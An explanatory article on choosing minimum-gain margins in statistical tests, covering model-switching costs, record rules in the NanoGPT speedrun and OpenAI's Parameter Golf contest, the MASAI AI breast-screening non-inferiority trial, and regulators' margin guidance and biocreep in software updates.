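A company can instead calculate its threshold from the decision it has to make. If it is considering a better but more expensive model, the break-even gain is

(extra price per task + switching cost / number of tasks) / cost of a failed task.

Suppose the new model costs 5 cents more per task and that switching costs $20,000 in testing and reprogramming. The company expects to run 100,000 tasks before it next changes models, and each failed task costs it $10 in staff time. The switch adds 25 cents to the cost of each task, so it pays only if the new model's success rate is at least 2.5 percentage points higher. For a company with a million tasks, the threshold is 0.7 points. These thresholds apply to the company's own tasks, and a gain on a public benchmark may not carry over to them.

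*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, IBM Research, July 2026) tries out a deployment rule of this form. In its example, a team replaces its current model only if the new one is at least two points better, so the null hypothesis includes a two-point margin.

Arviv and colleagues use a sequential test, so they do not fix the number of questions in advance. They give both models a batch of questions, check the result, and stop once they have shown a gain of at least two points or once such a gain looks unlikely. Each check is another chance for a false positive. With five evenly spaced checks and the usual cutoff of 1.96, an ordinary test of no difference has a false-positive rate of about 14% instead of 5%. They correct for this with a method that the statistician Stuart Pocock developed for clinical trials, which uses the same higher cutoff at every check.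 For five checks, that cutoff would be 2.41.

Arviv and colleagues simulated the rule with stored answers from the Open VLM Leaderboard, whose models interpret images as well as text. They drew 100 random pairs from the top 15 models and treated one model in each pair as the current one. On average, the rule needed 63% of the examples that a fixed-size test would have used, but they do not report how many replacements it approved or how often it was wrong. They also assumed the two-point break-even figure rather than deriving it from costs. A team can substitute its own figure without changing the rest of the method.

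A benchmark may be too small for such a rule. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If two models attempt each task once and their results differ on 16% of the tasks, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to show a gain above zero when the true gain is 4.4 points. Showing a gain above two points with the same power requires a true gain of 6.4 points.

The same difficulty arises when a company has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for a cheaper model. Basedash considered switching its chat agent, which answers questions about a company's data, to a model that was 70% cheaper. On its internal benchmark, the cheaper model scored 55.9% and the current one 63.1%. Basedash then calculated that the benchmark's minimum detectable effect was about 10 points. If that figure assumes the usual 80% power, the 95% interval for the loss in accuracy runs from almost zero to about 14 points.

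## Training contests that write the threshold into the rules

The organisers of a public contest can't calculate the smallest worthwhile gain from costs, as a company that knows its own costs can, but they must publish a rule for what counts as a record before the entries arrive. Two contests in training small language models set this rule differently. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan runs on GitHub, entrants compete to write the fastest program that trains a model to a fixed standard. In Parameter Golf, which OpenAI ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, entrants competed to train the best model they could in ten minutes, with the model and code together fitting into 16 megabytes. Both contests use eight Nvidia H100 chips and measure the result on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Both compare learning algorithms, because each entry is a training program that other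 people can run again.

### Loss, nats and bits per byte

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. Contests average this loss, measured in nats, over a validation text. The speedrun's target is an average loss of 3.28 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 3.76% for the correct token. Lowering the loss by 0.005 nats raises that probability to 3.78%.

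Entrants in Parameter Golf could choose how to divide the text into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions, so losses per token are not comparable between entries. The contest therefore scored bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × bytes per token).

In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) collected the contest's 2,037 pull requests (proposed additions to its code repository) and counted 1,810 submissions among them, of which 1,430 had usable scores. They report about 2.4 bytes per token for the starting vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 for the vocabulary of 8,192 that many entrants adopted later. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244 bits per byte, which corresponds to a loss of 2.04 nats per token with the small vocabulary and 3.14 with the large one.

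### A target and a margin

In February 2025 the speedrun's rules, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, required a new record to have a mean loss of 3.28 or less, with enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the program's mean loss is above 3.28. Jordan took this target from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the early language model GPT-2, which reached it in 45 minutes. A new entry also has to be faster than the previous record, but this test doesn't compare their times, and the rules set no minimum saving.

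An entry from May 2026 suggests that this had not changed. The blogger djdumpling and two classmates claimed a record of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the old one. They altered the model's attention mechanism, which lowered the loss slightly and let them train for 30 fewer steps. Their ten runs had a mean loss of 3.27865 and a standard deviation of 0.00105, so the mean was 4.1 standard errors below the target, with a p-value of 0.0014.

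The blog post presents that p-value as evidence that the new program has a lower loss than the old record, but the published figures give a p-value of about 0.1 for that comparison. The record does not depend on this comparison, because the rule requires only that the new program reach a loss of 3.28. The new program saved 0.55 seconds on the group's main machine, which is more than seven standard errors. But the baseline took 80.4 seconds on that machine and 85.9 on another, so a saving of half a second is meaningful only if both programs run on the same hardware.

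The Parameter Golf contest built a minimum gain into its significance test. According to Mintlify's *record submissions*, a copy of the contest's documentation from March 2026, an entry had to beat the current record by at least 0.005 nats and show this gain at p < 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the gain is at most 0.005 nats, which makes this a test against a margin. Smaller improvements did not qualify, however many runs supported them.

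Suppose three runs of a new entry beat the published record by an average of 0.0060 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. The standard error is 0.0004/√3, or 0.00023. The t-statistic is the average gain minus the gain assumed under H0, divided by the standard error. It works like a z-score but allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from a few runs.

| Null hypothesis | Distance from H0 | t | One-sided p | Result at p < 0.01 |
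|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain is zero or less | 0.0060 nats | 26 | 0.0007 | passes |
| Gain is at most 0.005 nats | 0.0010 nats | 4.3 | 0.025 | fails |

The entry is almost certainly better than the record, and its average gain is above the minimum, but three runs do not show convincingly that the true gain is also above it. With three runs, t must exceed 6.96, which here requires an average gain of 0.0066 nats. A fourth run that left the average and the spread unchanged would lower the required t to 4.54 and raise the entry's t to 5.0, so the entry would pass. With ten runs, an average gain of 0.0054 nats would be enough.

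This calculation treats the old record's score as exact. If that score is also an average of three runs with the same spread, the standard error of the gain rises to 0.00033 and p is about 0.019, so the entry still fails. (The p-value is slightly lower than before because six runs give a better estimate of the spread.)

Selection is a harder problem, because a record is the best of many entries and luck probably helped it. Fresh runs of the same program would tend to score a little worse, so a challenger measured against the published score has to beat that luck as well as the margin. Running the old program again with new random seeds removes this bias. djdumpling's group did this with the old speedrun record and got a mean loss of 3.27941 over ten runs. That is only 1.3 standard errors below the target of 3.28, so those runs would not have qualified it as a record. A lucky loss doesn't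 make the next speedrun entrant's task harder, though, because the target stays the same.

### How the margin worked in practice

The documentation gives no reason for choosing 0.005 nats, and OpenAI's retrospective on the contest, *What Parameter Golf taught us*, does not mention the figure. Noise between runs cannot fully explain the choice, because the requirement of p < 0.01 already accounts for that noise.

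The size of the margin was also unclear. One page of the documentation from Mintlify equates 0.005 nats with about 0.0072 bits per byte, which is correct only if each token is one byte long. Another page defines loss per token, which makes the minimum gain 0.0030 bits per byte with the small vocabulary and 0.0019 with the large one. The strictest reading requires nearly four times the gain of the most lenient, and an entrant who changed the vocabulary could not use nats per token at all. A margin in bits per byte would have avoided the problem.

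OpenAI accepted at least two records that fell short of the threshold on every reading of the rules. CodeSOTA (2026), a registry that imported the official leaderboard, lists an April entry that scored 1.0798 over three runs and beat an earlier record with a p-value of 0.020. It lists the earlier score as 1.081, so the gain was about 0.001 bits per byte, or 0.003 nats per token. The p-value is too high even for a test of whether the gain was above zero. For a test of whether the gain was above 0.005 nats, the p-value would be above 0.5, because the observed gain was smaller than that margin. The contest's final record had a similar gain, scoring 1.0565 against 1.0576, according to a blog post by leon2k2k2k that is also called *Parameter Golf*.

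The rules exempted entrants from supplying a p-value if they only made the code faster, without changing the machine learning. This exemption does not seem to cover either entry, since the April entry changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) and the final record changed how the entrant compressed the model. The exemption makes some sense, because faster code fits more training steps into ten minutes, and more steps of the same algorithm should help. But this reasoning gives only the direction of the change, not its size. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.001 nats, an entry with a true gain of 0.003 nats will beat the record by 0.005 nats or more in about 8% of single-run comparisons.

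OpenAI says that it reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and checked that each one broke the record when submitted, but it does not say that it checked the required margin. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that the best verified score improved by only 0.007 bits per byte in the last eight days. Enforcing the margin would therefore have allowed at most three records in that period on the most lenient reading, and none on the strictest.

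The required margin did not exclude faulty scores, which can exceed the record by a lot. According to leon2k2k2k, entries appeared on the day before the contest closed that beat the record by 0.011 and 0.015 bits per byte, well over the minimum however the rule is read. A widely copied script had put 40,000 of the 50,000 validation documents into the training data. The organisers disqualified these entries, although they would have met both the p-value and minimum-gain requirements.

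### Selection among thousands of entries

OpenAI received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, sometimes hundreds in a day. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using AI coding agents, and many submissions were small changes to the leading entries. If 2,000 entries made no difference, about 20 would falsely pass an ordinary test against zero at p < 0.01.

An entrant can pass the significance test with a useless change by submitting only favourable runs. Suppose a change has no effect, the standard deviation between runs is 0.0004 nats, and the entrant trains with 30 random seeds but submits only the best three. Those three will typically show an apparent gain of about 0.0007 nats. They will also lie close together, because they all come from the same end of the distribution, so the estimated standard error will be too small. With typical values for the best three of 30,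 p is about 0.007, which is low enough for the change to count as a record. The contest's rules discouraged picking seeds and threatened disqualification, but organisers can't easily detect runs that an entrant never submits.

A margin of 0.005 nats defeats this trick, since the apparent gain of 0.0007 is only a seventh of what the entrant needs. It also guards against honest luck, because the average of three runs of a useless change would have to be off by more than 20 standard errors to show a gain of 0.005 nats. This is a good practical argument for a margin in a contest full of automated entries, even though nobody has explained why the margin should be 0.005. However, a smaller margin would also have stopped most lucky entries, so the argument does not make 0.005 a measure of usefulness.

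In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on a track of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The track requires results to clear a statistical noise floor so that nobody can win by searching for lucky seeds. Organisers can also rerun a promising entry with their own seeds. This removes the effect of selection without excluding small gains, but they have to pay for the runs.

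A minimum gain reduces review work by limiting how many records there can be. Parameter Golf's best score fell by 0.168 bits per byte between the starting model and the final record. A minimum gain of 0.0072 would have allowed at most 23 records over that range, compared with 86 for a minimum of 0.0019. OpenAI had to build an automated system to sort submissions for human review, so limiting the number of records had some value for the organisers, whether or not the gains mattered to anyone else.

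### Small gains that add up

The speedrun shows what progress a minimum-gain rule might have excluded. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. The early gains were large. Record 21 took 3.00 minutes after a change in the timing rules, and the next 56 records roughly halved that, an average saving of about 1.3% each.

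djdumpling's measurements allow a rough comparison with Parameter Golf's margin. Removing 30 steps from the old record, with no other change, saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by 0.0038 nats. At that rate, 0.005 nats is worth about 2.2 seconds, or 2.7% of the running time. A rule that demanded this much would have turned away many of the later records, since their average saving was only half as large. It would also have excluded the three by AI systems that *Aster* (2026) lists, with savings of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The exchange rate comes from one version of the program and would have been different earlier in the contest.

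*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from one period in 2025, with a rough estimate of the time each one saved. The largest saved four seconds each. Eleven saved less than two seconds each, but together they accounted for 12 of the 28 seconds on the list.

A minimum gain would not necessarily have lost those 12 seconds, because entrants can combine changes. Three changes that each lower the loss by 0.002 nats should together lower it by 0.006 if they don't interfere with one another, which is enough to clear a margin of 0.005 given enough runs. But an entrant who finds the first change has a reason to keep it private until they have enough others to combine with it, because once it is published, someone else can add the last change and take the record. In the meantime, everyone else has to work without it. Combining changes also hides which of them work.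 Two changes that each lower the loss by 0.004 nats would still clear the margin when combined with a third that raises it by 0.002, and later entrants would copy all three.

Accepting small changes one at a time does not reliably prevent this either. Prime Intellect's agents kept adding components to their training programs and seldom tried removing any. When the researchers had the better agent remove components one by one and retune some settings, its record improved by about 20 steps, because some of the components were harmful.

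Paudel and Sheshappanavar found signs of the same problem in Parameter Golf. Across all entries, most of the popular techniques were associated with much better scores. Among the 429 best entries, nearly all of these advantages shrank to about zero or became slightly negative. This is weak evidence about any single technique, because the entries differed in many ways and nearly all the good ones shared the same core methods. But it suggests that many techniques spread partly because strong entries already contained them.

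The size of a single record is a poor guide to its practical importance, because few people need to train a 124-million-parameter model half a second faster. The speedrun is useful if its methods work on larger models, and some do. METR notes that Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and a colleague introduced in the third record, was later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Several records together also made it cheaper to train a larger model. According to the project's documentation, the October 2024 version of the program, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the larger GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline.

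Organisers who want to keep small gains could apply the margin to a series of records instead of to each one. They would accept any entry that showed a statistically significant gain on fresh seeds, and after every ten records they would compare the newest program with the one from ten records earlier. If each record had gained 0.002 nats, the total would be 0.020. Given the run-to-run variation of about 0.0014 nats that djdumpling measured, three runs of each program would normally be enough to show that the total exceeded 0.005. If most of the ten records had been due to luck, those runs would probably fail to show it.

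## A breast-screening trial with a margin fixed in advance

The Swedish researchers who planned MASAI, a trial of AI in breast screening, wanted to know whether AI could greatly reduce the work of reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) without causing an unacceptable rise in missed cancers. They registered their threshold three days before the first woman took part, and they gave a reason for it, whereas the Parameter Golf documentation does not explain why a record had to gain 0.005 nats.

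European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, but radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

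The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that found nothing and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so their rate is closely tied to patient harm.

### A null hypothesis of harm

As with compressed models, the lack of a significant difference would not have shown that AI was safe. MASAI therefore used a non-inferiority design, the one-sided version of an equivalence test, with a margin of 20%. The researchers could call AI-supported reading non-inferior only if they rejected the hypothesis that it made interval cancers at least 20% more common. The ratio below is the interval-cancer rate with AI divided by the rate without it:

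H0: ratio ≥ 1.2. H1: ratio < 1.2.

To test this, the researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ratio and reject H0 if its upper end is below 1.2. If the true ratio is exactly 1.2, they will wrongly reject H0 about 2.5% of the time.

The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), justifies the 20% margin with the phrase "considering the interplay of number of interval cancers and workload". *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a planned safety analysis, gives the same reason. Neither explains why this reason leads to 20% instead of 10% or 30%. The control group eventually had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so a 20% rise would mean about 35 more per 100,000 women screened.

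The safety analysis had its own threshold. The usual screening programme detected about five cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could have stopped the trial if the rate with AI had fallen to three. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the rate with AI was 6.1, with an interval of 5.4 to 6.9, so the trial continued.

### Non-inferior but not superior

Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 and a p-value of 0.41.

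| Null hypothesis | Ratios it covers | Interval of 0.65 to 1.18 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported reading is at least 20% worse | 1.2 or more | lies wholly below 1.2 | rejected, so non-inferior |
| AI-supported reading is at least 10% worse | 1.1 or more | extends above 1.1 | not rejected |
| The two rates are equal | 1 | contains 1 | not rejected, so superiority not shown |

The first and last rows are compatible because the data rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers but not a small rise, no change or a large fall. The researchers could test for superiority after non-inferiority without adjusting alpha, because a confidence interval wholly below 1 is also below 1.2. For superiority, the registration required the rate to be "clinically significantly lower" as well as statistically significantly lower, but did not specify by how much.

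The trial came close to failing. Recalculating the interval from the counts gives an upper end of 1.183, so the trial would have failed with a margin of 18%. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end would have been 1.21, above the actual margin.

Superiority would have been hard to show in a trial of this size, even with a very good reading method. The control group had 93 interval cancers, so the difference would have been significant only if the AI group had 68 or fewer, a reduction of at least 27%. In the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only about 20 to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. AI may notice subtler signs, however, since in other studies the same version of Transpara gave its top score to the earlier mammograms of 45% of women with interval cancers.

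Some reports described the fall as if the trial had established it. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, put "12% reduction" in the headline of its statement, *MASAI RCT*. A fall of 12% is the best single estimate, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%.

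The evidence that AI helped radiologists find cancer at screening is stronger. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had already reported 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it. Dividing these counts by the total cancers in each group, 420 and 355, gives the same sensitivities.

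About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening and would remain if the interval-cancer rates had been equal. Some of those cancers might never have harmed the woman, and finding them raises sensitivity but leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues took some reassurance from the fact that most of the extra cancers were invasive and the lowest grade of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue) did not increase. Follow-up over later screening rounds would show more clearly how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier.

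### What the saved readings are worth

In the safety analysis, AI reduced the number of readings by 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345. The reduction over the whole trial was 44.2%. Lång and colleagues estimated that the interim saving equalled 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour.

Saving radiologists' time can justify accepting a possible small loss if that time would do more good elsewhere. By the trial's figures, AI-supported reading saves about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women, or 1,840 hours at Lång and colleagues' speed. If interval cancers rose by the full 20%, there would be 35 more of them, or roughly one for every 52 hours saved. A health service could defend that trade-off if 52 hours of a radiologist's time prevented at least as much harm as one interval cancer causes, perhaps by shortening the wait for women who already have symptoms. In a Lancet news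 release quoted by AJMC (2026), Gommers suggested, without giving numbers, that radiologists could turn to other clinical tasks and that waiting times might fall.

Neither the registration nor Lång and colleagues' paper includes such a calculation. Lång and colleagues wrote that the willingness to pay for a lower workload was still to be determined, and the registration lists cost-effectiveness as a separate outcome. The 20% margin therefore concerns the right consequences, but the researchers did not derive its size from them. If the best estimate is correct, nobody has to accept more interval cancers in exchange for fewer readings, because AI reduced both. The margin matters because the trial could not rule out a small rise in interval cancers.

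### How regulators choose a margin

For medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes how to set a margin in two steps. Researchers first make a cautious estimate, from earlier trials, of M1, the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo. A new drug that might be worse than the existing one by more than M1 might not work at all. Researchers then use clinical judgement to choose M2, the largest acceptable loss of the existing drug's benefit, which cannot exceed M1 and is usually smaller.

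One of the FDA's examples is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1 points. Regulators decided a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so they halved the lower limit to get a margin of 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate larger than this margin, and the FDA approved the drug.

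The same reasoning can be used to check MASAI's margin, although MASAI was not a drug trial. The benefit at risk was that of the second radiologist. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If all of those would have become interval cancers with single reading, the MASAI margin of 0.35 per 1,000 would allow AI-supported reading to lose about four-fifths of the second reader's benefit. Some would probably have gone unnoticed until the next screening instead, so the margin might exceed the whole benefit. Non-inferiority alone is therefore weak evidence that AI made up for the missing reader. The rise in the detection rate from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women is better evidence.

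Regulators disagree about whether a new drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider margin if the drug is safer or has some other important advantage. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does not accept assumed advantages as a reason to widen the margin at the planning stage. Regulators may still accept a modest loss of benefit once the trial has demonstrated the advantage.

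The European rule prevents a company from lowering the standard by promising a benefit that never appears. That concern applies less to MASAI, whose design made a large saving in radiologists' work almost certain because a single radiologist would read about 90% of the examinations in the AI group. But the agency also wants a clinical justification for the size of the margin, and MASAI's published reason is too brief to provide one.

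The FDA guidance also warns that careless work can make a non-inferiority trial succeed. If patients in both groups receive much the same treatment, for instance, their results will look alike whether or not the new treatment is worse. This was a minor problem in MASAI, where 368 of the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group had standard reading instead, mostly because the software failed.

### Negotiated and generous margins

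M2 depends on judgement, so those who must meet it have reason to dispute it. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in Europe's drug industry, asked the FDA to drop M2 from its 2010 draft guidance and require only M1, calling the choice of M2 subjective and often poorly understood. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA kept M2 in the final guidance without redefining it.

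Practical limits also influence the choice of margin. The FDA acknowledges that large heart-disease trials seldom require a new drug to keep more than half of the old one's benefit, even where a stricter margin might be clinically reasonable, because the stricter margin would make the trials too large to run. The European draft calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin because it is achievable. It says that if a feasible trial cannot rule out an important loss, researchers should admit that they cannot demonstrate non-inferiority to the expected standard.

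A wide margin makes it much easier to show non-inferiority. The table shows the approximate chance that a trial the size of MASAI would find AI-supported reading non-inferior, assuming the control group's observed rate of interval cancers.

| Margin | Extra interval cancers allowed per 100,000 women | Chance of success if AI makes no difference | Chance of success if AI is 10% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
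| 10% | 18 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 35 | 24% | 9% |
| 50% | 88 | 79% | 58% |

The 20% margin was fairly strict compared with a 50% margin, under which a method that raised interval cancers by 10% would succeed more often than not. Lång and colleagues expected at least 80% power, but with the number of interval cancers that occurred, the trial would have had that much power only if AI reduced them by about 23%. If AI had made no difference, the trial would probably have failed. A wider margin would have made success more likely, but at greater risk to women.

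### Decline through successive replacements

Even a strict margin gives limited protection if each new method has to match only the one before it. Suppose that each of four successive methods has an interval-cancer rate 20% higher than its predecessor's. The rate would then more than double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Methods this much worse would seldom pass a trial, but smaller losses pass more easily and can also accumulate, which medical statisticians call biocreep.

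Software makes the problem more pressing because developers can update it far more often than a drug company can replace a drug. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a series of updates to a diagnostic program. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five points and at least one of them improved. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the last on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Every update met the rule, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower than at the start. After ten, both would be 6.25 points lower, a larger loss than the rule allowed in one update.

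When the simulated regulator compared each version only with the last one approved, both measures declined substantially. Feng and colleagues propose comparing each new version with every version approved earlier and limiting the number of wrong approvals over the whole series, which prevented the decline. Comparing new versions only with the original is a weaker safeguard, because a program that has improved can lose all its gains and still pass.

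In a second simulation, where updates alternately improved and declined, the stricter policies gave lower average performance than testing against the latest version alone, which was less demanding and so approved improvements more readily. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also notes that such methods guarantee their error rates only if patients and data stay much the same.

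Breast screening may soon face this problem. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and according to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported reading. If it becomes the standard, a later trial might compare it with a cheaper method, such as AI reading some mammograms alone. With the same 20% margin, that method could pass with up to 1.2 times as many interval cancers as AI-supported reading, which might have up to 1.18 times as many as reading by two radiologists. Together, these limits allow about 42% more interval cancers than with two radiologists. A rise that large is unlikely, but neither trial would have compared the new method directly with two radiologists.

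Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated software on them and compare its scores with the known outcomes. Researchers would test every version on the same cases, including the women in the control group whose cancers two radiologists missed. They could see whether a new version gives low scores to cancers the old one flagged, but not how radiologists would act on the new scores. Lång and colleagues therefore also call for continuous monitoring wherever clinics use the software.
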